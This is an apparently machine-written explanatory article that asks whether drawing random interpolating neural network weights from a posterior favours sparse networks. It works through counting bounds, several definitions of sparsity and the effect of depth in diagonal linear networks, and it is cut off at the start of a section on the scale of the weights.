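# Does sampling neural network weights from a posterior favour sparse networks, and how can one test it?

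## What does it mean to sample a network, and what could "sparse" mean?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually means changing the weights step by step, with some version of gradient descent, until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Modern networks tend to have far more weights than they need for this, so an enormous number of different weight settings fit the examples perfectly. Only some of those settings generalise, meaning that they also give right answers on new inputs.

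To study why training so often ends at a good weight setting, researchers have skipped training and instead picked a setting at random from all those that fit the training examples, then tested it on new inputs. In small experiments, networks picked this way have often done respectably, though researchers dispute how they compare with trained networks. One can also ask whether these networks are sparse, meaning that they use only a small part of their weights and neurons. The answer depends on what "at random" means and on what counts as sparse.

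### A network written out

The simplest network worth studying has two layers of weights:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Each of the $N$ terms is a hidden neuron, which forms a weighted sum of the inputs with its incoming weights $w_i$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. A common choice is the ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the sum of the neurons' activities, each multiplied by an outgoing weight $a_i$. For yes-or-no classification, the predicted class is the sign of $f(x)$.

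The number of hidden neurons $N$ is the width. The depth is the number of layers of weights, which is two here. A deeper network feeds the activities of one hidden layer into another. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each neuron's sum. $\theta$ stands for all the weights. With 784 inputs (a 28-by-28 image) and 100 hidden neurons, $\theta$ consists of 78,500 numbers.

A network interpolates when it fits every training example exactly. In classification, that means getting every label right, and whole regions of weight space satisfy this condition. When the targets are real numbers, randomly drawn continuous weights cannot be expected to match them exactly. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) therefore count a network as interpolating if all its outputs lie within a tolerance $\tau$ of the targets, and they suggest interpreting $\tau$ as numerical precision, for example one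 millionth.

### Prior, posterior, and guess and check

The prior over weights is the distribution from which one draws $\theta$ before seeing any data. People often loosely call it uniform, although no uniform distribution exists over all real numbers. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses two substitutes. The first gives each weight one of $Q$ allowed values with equal probability. The second groups the weights into vectors of fixed length that point in random directions. Another common choice is a Gaussian prior, which draws each weight independently from a bell curve centred on zero.

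The posterior is what remains of the prior once the data have ruled out every setting that fails to fit:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \begin{cases} P(\theta)/p & \text{if } \theta \text{ interpolates} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the total prior probability of all interpolating settings. The factor $1/p$ cancels when we compare two such settings, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. The prior alone therefore determines which interpolating network one is likely to draw. A uniform prior makes all interpolating settings equally likely, while a Gaussian prior gives higher density to those with smaller weights, regardless of their other properties.

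Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, reach the same result by penalising training error rather than ruling it out from the start. They give each setting of the weights a probability proportional to $P_0(\theta)\,e^{-\beta L(\theta)}$, where $P_0$ is the prior and $L$ is the squared error on the training data. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of settings with nonzero error goes to zero. For the remaining settings, $L$ is zero and the exponential factor is one, so their relative probabilities depend only on $P_0$. If posterior samples are sparse, the sparsity must therefore come from the prior or the shape of the interpolating set, since no optimiser is involved.

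The most literal way to draw from this posterior is guess and check, which Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran on small problems in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. This method draws a complete weight setting from the prior, tests it on the training set, and starts again if it gets any example wrong. The first setting that passes is the sample. The chance that the procedure stops at draw number $t$ with the setting $\theta$ is $(1-p)^{t-1}P(\theta)$, and summing over all $t$ gives $P(\theta)/p$, which is the posterior. For numerical targets, *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) uses the same loop but accepts a draw if its training loss is at most $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01 in its experiment. The waiting time grows so fast with the number of training examples that one set of guess-and-check experiments stopped at 32, as *Revisiting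 the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) points out.

### The most probable network and a typical one

Sampling from the posterior differs from picking its peak, the most probable network (called the MAP estimate). In high dimensions, a sampled network can have very little in common with the one at the peak.

If a network has only two weights, each with a standard Gaussian prior, the prior density is highest at (0, 0) and falls equally in every direction. If we draw many weight pairs from this prior, about 0.5% of them land in a disc of radius 0.1 around (0, 0). About 6% land in a ring of width 0.1 at distance 1. The density in the ring is only about 60% of the peak, but the ring has twenty times the area of the disc.

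More dimensions make the imbalance worse. If we divide the space into equal boxes with one centred on the peak, that box has two neighbours in one dimension and $3^D - 1$ in $D$ dimensions. Betancourt (2017), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, uses this count to explain why the neighbourhood of the peak contains hardly any of the volume. Loredo and Wolpert (2024), in *Bayesian inference*, note that draws from a 30-dimensional standard Gaussian lie in a shell about 5.4 standard deviations from the peak. This distance is generally about $\sqrt{D}$, or about 280 standard deviations for the 78,500 weights of the image network above.

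Their other example is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, flipped 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, which is about $10^{120}$ times as probable as any given sequence with 800 heads. But practically every real run has roughly 800 heads, because there are so many such sequences.

These figures describe a Gaussian before conditioning on any data. Conditioning on a training set changes the distribution, but if a network has many more weights than examples, the data barely constrain the weights in many directions, and the same arithmetic should roughly hold there. Some classifiers have no most probable interpolating network. If the network has no biases and its answer is the sign of $f(x)$, halving every weight leaves all the labels unchanged and raises the Gaussian density, and this can be repeated indefinitely.

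A uniform prior also shows how sampling differs from picking the most probable option. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as strings of $C$ bits, where the machine ignores everything after the first END marker. Every string is equally probable, so a rule that picks the most probable string has no basis for choosing among them. Sampling can still favour some behaviours. If a program ends within the first 10 bits, every string that starts with those bits behaves the same way, so sampling produces that behaviour with probability at least $2^{-10}$, however large $C$ is. Similarly, a prior over weights induces a prior over functions, which can be very uneven even when the prior over weights is flat.

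### Where the question comes from

The main theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues is that a random interpolating network generalises well if some much narrower network could have produced the labels. They address sparsity in one paragraph of their closing discussion, where they ask in the heading whether posterior sampling "bias[es] towards sparse representations".

They write that their results indicate that it does. To see whether the same happens in other models, they sampled linear diagonal networks, which are linear models in which each coefficient is a product of several weights. The prior was Gaussian and the true solution had a single nonzero coefficient. The samples leaned towards a sparser predictor only when the networks were deep enough. Depths 2 and 3 improved little on depth 1, while larger depths seemed to help significantly. They contrast this with their theorem, which already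 holds at depth 2. The paragraph reporting this experiment has no plot, and it does not give the number of inputs, the size of the training sets or the depth of the deeper networks. The result is worth following up, but it is rather weak evidence.

It also conflates three things that don't have to go together. The heading is about representations, the theorem is about how well a function predicts, and the experiment is about the coefficients of a linear function. The theorem's proof does involve sparse networks, since it counts wide networks whose surplus neurons are disconnected. But the proof only requires such networks to be numerous enough, which doesn't imply that a sampled network is one of them.

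### Four senses of "sparse"

The simplest kind of sparsity is weight sparsity, where most individual weights are zero or small enough to ignore. People who prune a network by deleting connections want this kind.

Neuron sparsity means that few hidden neurons are relevant, where a neuron is relevant if removing it changes the network's outputs on the data distribution. The other neurons may have weights of any size. For example, if $a_i = 0$ in the formula above, $w_i$ can take any value. Buzaglo and colleagues distinguish this from weight sparsity, describing their narrow network as sparse in neurons and the subnetworks of the lottery ticket hypothesis (the claim that random networks contain small subnetworks that can perform as well as the whole) as sparse in weights. Removing neurons one at a time is an imperfect test of relevance, because two neurons with equal incoming weights and opposite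 outgoing weights cancel, but removing either one alone changes the output.

A code is sparse when only a few hidden neurons carry task information in their activities, the values $\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky define a neuron's code as the subset of classes that activate it. They call coding sparse if only a small subset of neurons have codes, redundant if a large subset of neurons shares each code, and analog if all neurons respond to all classes with different strengths. They also warn against relying only on the pattern of the kernel, a common summary of a hidden layer. The kernel is the average over neurons of the product of each neuron's activities on two inputs. If each of two classes activates a single neuron in one network and half of the neurons in another, the two networks' kernels are identical up to an overall factor, so the kernel's pattern does not reveal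 the difference.

Last, a sparse predictor is a function that depends on few inputs, or a linear function with few nonzero coefficients, whether or not the network's weights are sparse.

Two networks with three inputs and four ReLU neurons show how much these senses of sparsity can differ. In network A, all four neurons have incoming weights (2, −1, 3) and the outgoing weights are (1, 0, 0, 0), so the network computes $\sigma(2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3)$. In network B, the incoming weights are (1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1), and the outgoing weights are (1, −1, 1, −1). Because $\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z) = z$, the first pair of neurons contributes $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and the second pair contributes $x_1 - x_2 - x_3$, which add up to $2x_1$. For independent inputs spread evenly around zero, the count is as follows.

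| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Relevant neurons | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Neurons whose activity is informative about the output | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Inputs that affect the output | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Network A is sparse only in its relevant neurons, and network B is sparse only as a predictor. Evidence for one kind of sparsity therefore supports another only if there is an argument connecting the two.

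### When nothing is exactly zero

If each weight is drawn uniformly from $Q$ values that include zero, it is exactly zero with prior probability $1/Q$. This is a quarter for $Q = 4$ and about one in four billion for $Q = 2^{32}$. Under a Gaussian or any other continuous prior, the probability that a weight equals zero, or any other single value, is zero. If the interpolating weight settings have positive prior probability, conditioning on correct labels keeps this probability at zero, as it does for any event with prior probability zero.

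With such priors, "sparse" has to mean that many weights are negligible, and one must say how small "negligible" is. A standard Gaussian weight falls within 0.01 of zero in about 0.8% of draws and within 0.1 in about 8%, so a tenfold change in the cut-off changes the count of negligible weights about tenfold. A single weight's size is also a poor guide to its importance, because in a ReLU network one can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight without changing the function. It is therefore better to threshold the neuron's effect on the output.

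When weights are continuous, the wide networks that copy a small network weight for weight occupy zero volume, so Madhow and Wang let each copied weight vary within a small interval around its original value in their proofs. They give the surplus neurons strongly negative biases, which keep the weighted sums below zero and the ReLU outputs at exactly zero. A neuron can therefore, with positive probability, have exactly no effect on the output even though none of its weights is zero. This depends on biases, bounded inputs and the flat part of the ReLU. The continuous two-layer networks that Buzaglo and colleagues analyse have no biases and use a leaky ReLU, which passes on a scaled version of negative sums, so practically every neuron has at least a slight effect on $f(x)$.

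This problem is familiar from regression. In *Multiple testing with the horseshoe*, Banerjee, Castillo and Villers (2026) study a prior that concentrates probability near zero but never produces an exact zero, so deciding which coefficients are nonzero requires an added rule. Spike-and-slab priors avoid this by placing positive probability on zero itself, but they make computation harder. One added rule, from *Adaptive Shrinkage with a Nonparametric Bayesian Lasso* (2024), sets a coefficient to zero when more than half of its posterior probability lies within one posterior standard deviation of zero.

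That rule applies to one specific coefficient across the whole posterior, and it does not carry over directly to hidden neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer changes neither the network's function nor its density under the usual priors, so every neuron in the layer has the same distribution over the full posterior. Averaging across draws would erase the difference between neurons in use and idle ones, so the threshold has to be applied within each sampled network.

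## Why does a uniform prior over weights favour functions that a narrow network can compute?

A uniform prior over weights can be very uneven over functions, because some functions are computed by many more weight settings than others. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that any function a narrow network can compute gets a large enough share of the prior probability for a sampled network to generalise. Their proof has quite different consequences for weight sparsity and neuron sparsity.

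In the bit-string example, the machine ignores everything after the first END marker. If the strings have 1,000 bits, a program that ends after 10 bits has a share of at least $2^{-10}$ of the strings, while one that needs all 1,000 bits has only one string, a share of $2^{-1000}$. Short programs are favoured entirely because the ignored bits can take any value, since the prior contains no explicit preference for them.

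The effect disappears without the ignored bits. Buzaglo and colleagues also consider a uniform draw from the list of valid programs, each cut off at its END marker. Every program then appears once, so a function with a 10-bit program is no likelier than one that needs 1,000 bits, unless the language has several programs for the same function. A uniform prior therefore favours simple functions only if more parameter settings compute them. In a network, the bits after END correspond to the incoming weights of a neuron that the next layer ignores.

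### From one probability to a number of examples

Suppose a teacher network produced the labels. Let $\tilde p$ be the prior probability that a random student gives the teacher's label on every input, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. Such a student fits any training set, so the prior probability $p$ of fitting the data falls as examples accumulate, but never below $\tilde p$.

Buzaglo and colleagues show that if $\tilde p < 1/2$ and $\delta < 1/5$, a sampled student has an error below $\varepsilon$ on new inputs with probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of training examples $n$ exceeds

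$$\frac{-\ln \tilde p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The probability $1-\delta$ covers both the luck of the training set and the luck of the draw. The proof treats the sample as the output of guess and check:

1. Draw students $h_1, h_2, \dots$ from the prior before looking at any data. Guess and check returns the first one that fits.
2. The chance that none of the first $\tau$ students equals the teacher is $(1-\tilde p)^\tau$. If $\tau$ is about $\ln(2/\delta)/\tilde p$, this chance is at most $\delta/2$.
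3. If one of them does equal the teacher, the search stops there or earlier. The returned student is then one of $\tau$ candidates that existed before the data did.
4. A candidate with an error above $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The chance that any of the $\tau$ candidates manages this is at most $\tau e^{-\varepsilon n}$, which drops below $\delta/2$ once $n$ exceeds $\ln(2\tau/\delta)/\varepsilon$.

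Putting the value of $\tau$ into the last expression gives $-\ln\tilde p$ plus two small terms in $\delta$, which Buzaglo and colleagues bound above by $3\ln(2/\delta)$.

A shorter argument without guess and check confirms the result, with a slightly better constant. Students with an error above $\varepsilon$ start with a total prior probability of at most 1, and on average at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ of it remains after $n$ examples. Students that equal the teacher keep all of their prior probability $\tilde p$. The high-error students' expected share of the posterior is therefore at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}/\tilde p$, which is below $\delta$ once $n$ exceeds $(-\ln\tilde p + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$.

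Either way, everything depends on $-\ln\tilde p$. The number of weights in the student does not appear except through it.

### Counting students that copy the teacher

The two-layer network without biases from the previous section has $d$ inputs and $N$ hidden neurons, and the teacher has $N^*$ hidden neurons. Each weight is equally likely to take any of $Q$ values, one of which is zero.

To find students that equal the teacher, let $N^*$ of the student's neurons copy the teacher's neurons, incoming and outgoing weights alike. This fixes $N^*(d+1)$ weights. Then set the outgoing weights of the other $N-N^*$ neurons to zero, which fixes one weight per neuron. The incoming weights of these surplus neurons can take any values, since nothing downstream depends on them. In total the recipe fixes $N^*d + N$ weights, so

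$$\tilde p \ge Q^{-(N^*d+N)}, \qquad -\ln\tilde p \le (N^*d+N)\ln Q.$$

Suppose there are 10 inputs, the teacher has width 2, the student has width 100, and weights take values in {−1, 0, 1}. The student then has 1,100 weights. The recipe fixes 20 + 100 = 120 of them, so $-\ln\tilde p$ is at most $120\ln 3 = 131.8$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives (131.8 + 11.1)/0.1, or about 1,430 examples, and the shorter argument gives about 1,350.

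Without the teacher argument, we would have to consider all $3^{1100}$ students. The logarithm of that number is 1,208.5, so the standard bound for a finite class of functions requires about 12,100 examples. That bound holds for every student that fits the data. The teacher argument requires fewer examples only because 980 incoming weights are free.

The example makes most sense with real-valued inputs. If each of the ten inputs were ±1, there would be only 1,024 possible input vectors, and 1,430 random examples would include about three quarters of them.

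The prior gives the teacher far more probability than a function that needs the whole student. If only one weight setting computes a function, apart from reorderings of the 100 neurons, that function's prior probability is $100!\cdot 3^{-1100}$, or about $e^{-845}$, while the teacher's is at least $e^{-132}$. But there are so many more functions that need many neurons that, before any data arrive, they make up nearly all of the prior. A random student has at most two nonzero outgoing weights with a probability of only about $4\times10^{-44}$, so examples are needed to rule out the rest.

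### Deeper networks and other architectures

In a deeper network, a surplus neuron sends its activity to several neurons in the next layer. To silence it, one must set its weight to zero at each of the teacher's neurons there, though not at the surplus ones. For widths $d_1,\dots,d_L$ in the student and $d^*_1,\dots,d^*_L$ in the teacher, with $d_0^*=d_0$ inputs, Buzaglo and colleagues obtain

$$-\ln\tilde p \le \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(d^*_l\,d_{l-1} + d^*_l\right)\ln Q$$

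for plain networks with biases. The activation function must satisfy $\sigma(0)=0$. The leading term multiplies a teacher width by a student width, so the bound lies very roughly at the geometric mean of the teacher's size and the student's.

They also analyse scaled-neuron networks, in which each hidden neuron multiplies its weighted sum by an extra adjustable number. Common normalisation methods include such a factor. Setting this number and the bias to zero silences the neuron at a price of two parameters, however many neurons listen to it. The bound becomes

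$$-\ln\tilde p \le \ln Q\,\Big(2\sum_{l=1}^{L} d_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} d^*_{l-1}d^*_l\Big).$$

For example, with 784 inputs, a plain student with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has about 1.79 million parameters, and a teacher with two hidden layers of 20 has 16,141. The plain recipe fixes 36,721 of the student's parameters. The scaled recipe fixes 20,102, only about a quarter more than the teacher has. Scaling helps when the teacher's next layer has more than two neurons. In the two-layer example it would increase the number of fixed parameters, because silencing a neuron there already requires fixing only one weight.

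The same counting works for convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images, with channels in place of neurons. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how narrow a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the accuracy of standard networks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because nobody knows how narrow a teacher for real photographs could be. For ResNet18, with an error of 0.3 and two-bit weights, the teacher could have about one eighth of the channels in each layer, or roughly 241,000 parameters. For ResNet50, with an error of 0.25, the fraction is one twentieth. They can't confirm that such teachers exist, since ordinary training might fail to find them, so the theorem's main premise is untested on realistic data.

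In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) extended the argument to transformers, the architecture behind language models, with weights of fixed precision. Their bound for guess and check contains the product of the student's and teacher's widths, while the one for an arbitrary interpolating transformer contains the student's width squared. As with the plain networks above, they count the many ways to embed a small teacher in a large student. Their transformers have no positional encodings or layer normalisation, so the result doesn't directly cover the models in everyday use.

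### Sampling compared with an explicit preference for small networks

If a narrow teacher exists, one could also look for a small network directly. Buzaglo and colleagues compare posterior sampling with rules that pick the interpolating network with the smallest width, the fewest nonzero parameters, or the smallest weights.

For the narrowest network, the number of examples needed depends only on the teacher. In the worked example, the teacher has 22 weights, and about 270 examples are enough if one knows the right width in advance.

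The rule that picks the sparsest network has to pay for not knowing where the nonzero weights are. If the teacher has $M$ parameters, the bound is

$$n \ge \frac{2M\ln(M+d_0) + M\ln Q + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $M = 22$ this comes to about 1,800 examples, more than the 1,430 for sampling. This doesn't show that sampling beats an explicit search for sparsity, because both figures are upper bounds. The derivation of the 1,800 figure also drops a factor of $1/M!$ near the end, and keeping that factor lowers the figure to about 1,230, which is less than the figure for sampling.

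The dependence on the student's width is more informative, because it doesn't hinge on such details:

| Rule | Sufficient examples, student width 100 | Sufficient examples, student width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any fit of width 2 | 270 | 270 |
| Sparsest fit | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Posterior sample | 1,430 | 11,300 |
| Any fit of full width | 12,100 | 120,900 |

Each additional student neuron raises the number of examples that the guarantee for sampling requires by $\ln 3/0.1$, or about 11, but doesn't change the number required for the sparsest network. So the theorem's guarantee for posterior sampling is weaker than the one a real preference for sparsity would give.

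Rules that keep the weights small are harder to compare. Known bounds based on the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) don't depend on the student's width, but they grow exponentially with depth. They also require the teacher's output to stay some distance, called the margin, from zero. With whole-number inputs and weights, the margin is at least 1 and the bound scales as $Q^{O(L)}$, whereas the counting bound grows only with $\ln Q$.

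### Continuous weights

With continuous weights, the recipe above has probability zero, so Buzaglo and colleagues require only that the copy be close enough to fit the training set. In their two-layer leaky ReLU networks, each neuron's incoming weight vector points in a uniformly random direction, and so does the vector of all outgoing weights.

Each teacher neuron switches between its two slopes at a flat boundary through the origin. If every training input lies at an angle of more than $\alpha$ from each of these boundaries, a student neuron whose incoming vector is within $\alpha$ of a teacher neuron's uses the same slope as that teacher neuron on every training input. In $d_0$ dimensions, a random direction is within $\alpha$ of the teacher neuron's vector with probability roughly $(\sin\alpha)^{d_0}$.

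A second margin, $\beta$, keeps the teacher's final output away from zero. It allows the student's vector of outgoing weights to deviate by an angle $\gamma$ from the teacher's, where $\cos\gamma = \cos\beta/\cos\alpha$. Up to smaller terms, the result is

$$-\ln p \le -d_1^*d_0\ln\sin\alpha - d_1\ln\sin\gamma + \tfrac12 d_1^*\ln d_0.$$

This guarantee has the same structure as the previous one, with the logarithms of the margins in place of $\ln Q$. Its left side contains $p$ rather than $\tilde p$ because these students only have to agree with the teacher on the training set. Its failure probability is also larger by $\lambda$, the probability that the data lack the margins.

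These margins are a serious restriction. For Gaussian inputs, Buzaglo and colleagues found that they are close to numerical precision, which makes the continuous bound no better than the one for quantised weights. Their definition of $\beta$ also includes the square root of the student's width, so for a fixed teacher and fixed data, $\beta$ shrinks as the student widens, and the bound grows somewhat faster than the width.

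Here too, "silenced" has a weaker meaning. The surplus neurons may all be active at a low level, but together they account for at most a fraction $\sin^2\gamma$ of the squared length of the outgoing vector.

### The theorem limits weight sparsity

The students in the count have few relevant neurons, but most of their weights are not zero. In the worked example, 980 incoming weights are free, and about two thirds of them, or 650, are −1 or 1. The rest are zero, as are 98 outgoing weights, so roughly 39% of all weights are zero, compared with 33% in a random draw from the prior.

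One might still hope that other students in the posterior are much sparser. A short calculation rules this out. For any property of the weights,

$$P(\text{property}\mid\text{fits the data}) \le \frac{P(\text{property})}{p} \le \frac{P(\text{property})}{\tilde p}.$$

By a standard tail bound for coin flips, the prior probability that at least 60% of the 1,100 weights are zero is below $2\times10^{-71}$. Dividing by $3^{-120}$, which is about $6\times10^{-58}$, gives a posterior probability below $10^{-13}$. This bound holds for every training set that the teacher labelled, however large.

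The limit is much tighter for larger networks. With 784 inputs, a teacher of width 2 and a student of width 10,000, the recipe fixes 11,568 of 7.85 million weights. The same calculation shows that the share of zeros in practically every posterior sample is within three percentage points of one third. Because the prior gives the teacher's function a relatively high probability, the posterior over weights stays close to the prior. This high probability makes the sampled network generalise, but it also prevents the weights from being sparse, at least when the prior is uniform and few of its values are zero.

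The inequality places no such limit on neuron sparsity. The prior probability that 98 particular outgoing weights are all zero is $3^{-98}$, which is larger than $3^{-120}$, so the bound on the posterior probability exceeds 1.

### A lower bound does not describe the typical sample

The proof doesn't show whether sampled students have few relevant neurons. It counts the students with silent neurons because they are easy to count. Other students may also compute the same function as the teacher, and if they are more numerous, a typical sample will be one of them.

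Some of the slack arises because the recipe fixes the positions of the two teacher neurons, although they could occupy any of 9,900 ordered pairs of positions in the student. Counting all of these pairs lowers $-\ln\tilde p$ by 9.2 and leaves the students just as sparse.

Cancelling pairs of surplus neurons, with equal incoming weights and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, matter more, because both neurons count as relevant. The 98 surplus neurons form 4,753 possible pairs, each with two ways to assign the signs, and the second neuron in a pair has the same incoming weights as the first with probability $3^{-d}$. So for every student in which all 98 are silent, there are $2\cdot4753/3^{d}$ students with one such pair. This ratio is 0.16 for 10 inputs and about 350 for 3 inputs. With 3 inputs, the students in the original count are therefore a small minority even among those that compute the teacher's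 function exactly.

The bound is looser when weights have higher precision. With 32-bit weights, exact zeros are so rare that the bound in the worked example rises to about 26,700 examples. But the predicted class depends only on the sign of the output, and a sufficiently small outgoing weight will often leave every sign unchanged. Students whose surplus neurons have small outgoing weights may then far outnumber those whose surplus neurons are silent.

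A proof of this type can also work without silent neurons. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) bounds how far the posterior moves from the prior in very wide networks. It also starts from a fixed teacher, but it clones the teacher's neurons and "thickens" the clones so that they occupy a positive volume. In the resulting student, many neurons together compute what one teacher neuron computes. Two proofs can thus reach the same kind of conclusion even if one uses a student with many silent neurons and the other a student with none, which is a good reason not to infer from such a proof how sparse sampled networks are.

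### The cost of silencing a neuron and of matching one

There is nevertheless a decent argument that silent neurons should be common. In the worked example, silencing a neuron fixes one weight, which has a probability of 1/3. Matching a teacher neuron fixes its 10 incoming weights, which has a probability of 1 in 59,049 before counting the outgoing weight. Keeping a surplus neuron active is similarly improbable, because another neuron has to cancel its contribution, which normally requires matching incoming weights.

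If a student must equal the teacher everywhere and has many inputs, a surplus neuron is by far most likely to be silent. With 784 inputs, a cancelling pair is so improbable that no realistic width makes up for it. This is probably the best case for the claim that posterior sampling favours neuron sparsity.

This argument assumes that the student equals the teacher everywhere, but the posterior only requires the right labels on $n$ examples. If $n$ is small, a surplus neuron can be active without another neuron cancelling it, as long as it doesn't flip any of those $n$ labels. Silencing it, which lowers the prior probability by a factor of 3, then gains little.

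Suppose guess and check finds a fitting student of width 100 about once in $10^{12}$ draws, which is already a very long search. Under the ternary prior, the probability that at most 25 of the 100 outgoing weights are nonzero is below $2\times10^{-16}$. By the inequality from the discussion of weight sparsity, the posterior probability is therefore below 2 in 10,000. So if guess and check can solve a problem of this width in that many draws, the posterior will rarely give 75 or more neurons an outgoing weight of zero. The theorem's 1,430 examples also guarantee only an error below 10%, which a student can achieve without being an exact copy of the teacher.

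For real-valued targets, one can see the change from one regime to the other by counting dimensions. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* shows that, for noiseless targets and networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, a random exact interpolator equals the teacher with probability 1 once the number of examples reaches D − d + 1. Here D is the dimension of the weight space and d is the dimension of the set of students that equal the teacher. If the weights in the worked example are continuous, the weight space has 1,100 dimensions and the students with 98 silent neurons form a set of 980 dimensions. So 121 examples are enough, one more than the number of weights that the counting recipe fixes.

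With 20 examples, the interpolating set normally has 1,080 dimensions. The students in it with 98 silent neurons fill only about 982, so a uniform draw has zero probability of picking one. From 121 examples on, only students that compute the same function as the teacher remain, and those with 98 silent neurons form the set with the most dimensions. Replacing two silent neurons with a cancelling pair, or one silent neuron with a duplicate of a teacher neuron, loses nine dimensions. If these are the only alternatives, practically every sample has exactly two active neurons.

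This sharp switch depends on exact real-valued targets, each of which removes a dimension from the set of solutions. A class label carries much less information. A sampler that accepts small errors also lands more often near exact solutions where the error rises slowly as the weights move away, so it doesn't sample the exact solutions uniformly.

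## How deep must a sampled linear network be before its predictor is sparse?

A diagonal linear network computes an ordinary linear function, $f(x)=\sum_j b_j x_j$, but builds each coefficient from $D$ weights:

$$b_j = w_{1,j}\,w_{2,j}\cdots w_{D,j}.$$

Each input has its own chain of $D$ weights, with no connections between chains. At $D=1$ this is linear regression. Extra depth adds no new functions, so it only changes the prior over the coefficients. Any sparsity that depth adds must therefore come from how the weights encode the function.

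If each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, one zero in a chain makes the coefficient zero, whatever values the other weights take. The prior probability of a zero coefficient at depth $D$ is $1-(2/3)^D$, which is 33% at depth 1, 56% at depth 2 and 98% at depth 10. The same redundancy makes silent neurons common in the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues. Gaussian weights never produce exact zeros, but a weaker version of the effect remains.

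### The reported experiment

In their brief experiment with these networks, Buzaglo and colleagues saw a marked gain only beyond depth 3. There seems to be no published replication. They report a bias towards a sparser predictor but compare depths by how well they generalise, and a lower test error doesn't show that the other coefficients are near zero. They also omit two details that affect what the result means: the variance of the weights, which matters about as much as depth, and whether a coefficient is a product of $D$ independent weights or, as in some versions of the model, the $D$-th power of a single weight. The model is simple enough that one can calculate much of what should happen.

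### What multiplying Gaussians does

If all weights are independent standard Gaussians, the variance of $b$ is 1 at every depth. Its kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, is $3^D$ because each weight contributes a factor of 3. It therefore rises from 3 at depth 1 to 9 at depth 2, 27 at depth 3 and 59,049 at depth 10. With the variance fixed, this means most coefficients become very small while a few become very large.

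At depth 2, the density of $b$ is $K_0(|b|)/\pi$, where $K_0$ is a modified Bessel function (*On Stein's method for products of normal random variables*, 2013). This density goes to infinity at zero, but only as fast as $\ln(1/|b|)$. *On products of Gaussian random variables* (2017) derives a series for the density, in powers and logarithms, for any number of factors. With $D$ factors, the density grows like $\ln(1/|b|)^{D-1}$ near zero.

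Logarithms grow slowly, so the peak contains little probability at small depths. Only 3.6% of coefficients lie within 0.01 of zero at depth 2, compared with 0.8% at depth 1.

For a standard Gaussian weight $w$, the mean of $\log|w|$ is −0.635, so each extra layer multiplies the typical size of a coefficient by about 0.53. Ten layers multiply it by 0.0017. None of the ten weights has to be small, so the predictor can become sparse even if the weights are not.

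### Two coefficients that must add up to one

With two inputs and a single training example, $x=(1,1)$ with target 1, every interpolating network has $b_1+b_2=1$. If $p_D$ is the prior density of one coefficient, the posterior density at $(b_1,b_2)=(t,\,1-t)$ is proportional to $p_D(t)\,p_D(1-t)$.

At depth 1, the density of the split $(t, 1-t)$ is proportional to $e^{-(t-1/2)^2}$, a bell curve centred on the equal split. At depth 2, it is proportional to $K_0(|t|)K_0(|1-t|)$, which is $0.924^2=0.855$ at the equal split and $2.427\times0.487=1.181$ at (0.1, 0.9), about 1.4 times as high. The ratio between these two densities rises to 1.9 at depth 3 but never exceeds 7 at any depth, because the additional probability goes to splits far more unequal than (0.1, 0.9).

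Deep products favour unequal splits because they are rarely as large as 0.5 or 1. At large depth, each additional layer lowers the density at any such value by about a fifth. An equal split needs two of these rare products, while a very unequal split needs only one, plus a small product, which is common. Each additional layer therefore raises the odds of a very unequal split over an equal one by roughly a quarter.

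We can call a sample lopsided if its smaller coefficient is at most a tenth of the larger one in absolute value. Numerical integration gives these approximate figures:

| Depth | Kurtosis of a coefficient | Prior share within 0.01 of zero | Lopsided samples when $b_1+b_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8% | 18% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.6% | 32% |
| 3 | 27 | 9% | 45% |
| 5 | 243 | 26% | 66% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 67% | 90% |

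The predictor becomes sparse gradually as depth increases. Depth 3 already makes a noticeable difference in this example, so the example doesn't fully explain why Buzaglo and colleagues saw so little improvement at that depth. The number of inputs is probably part of the reason. Under the prior, 92% of coefficients exceed 0.1 in size at depth 1, 64% at depth 3 and about 12% at depth 10. With a hundred irrelevant inputs and few training examples, a depth-3 sample is likely to keep dozens of coefficients above 0.1, and their contributions to the prediction error add up.

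### The scale of the weights

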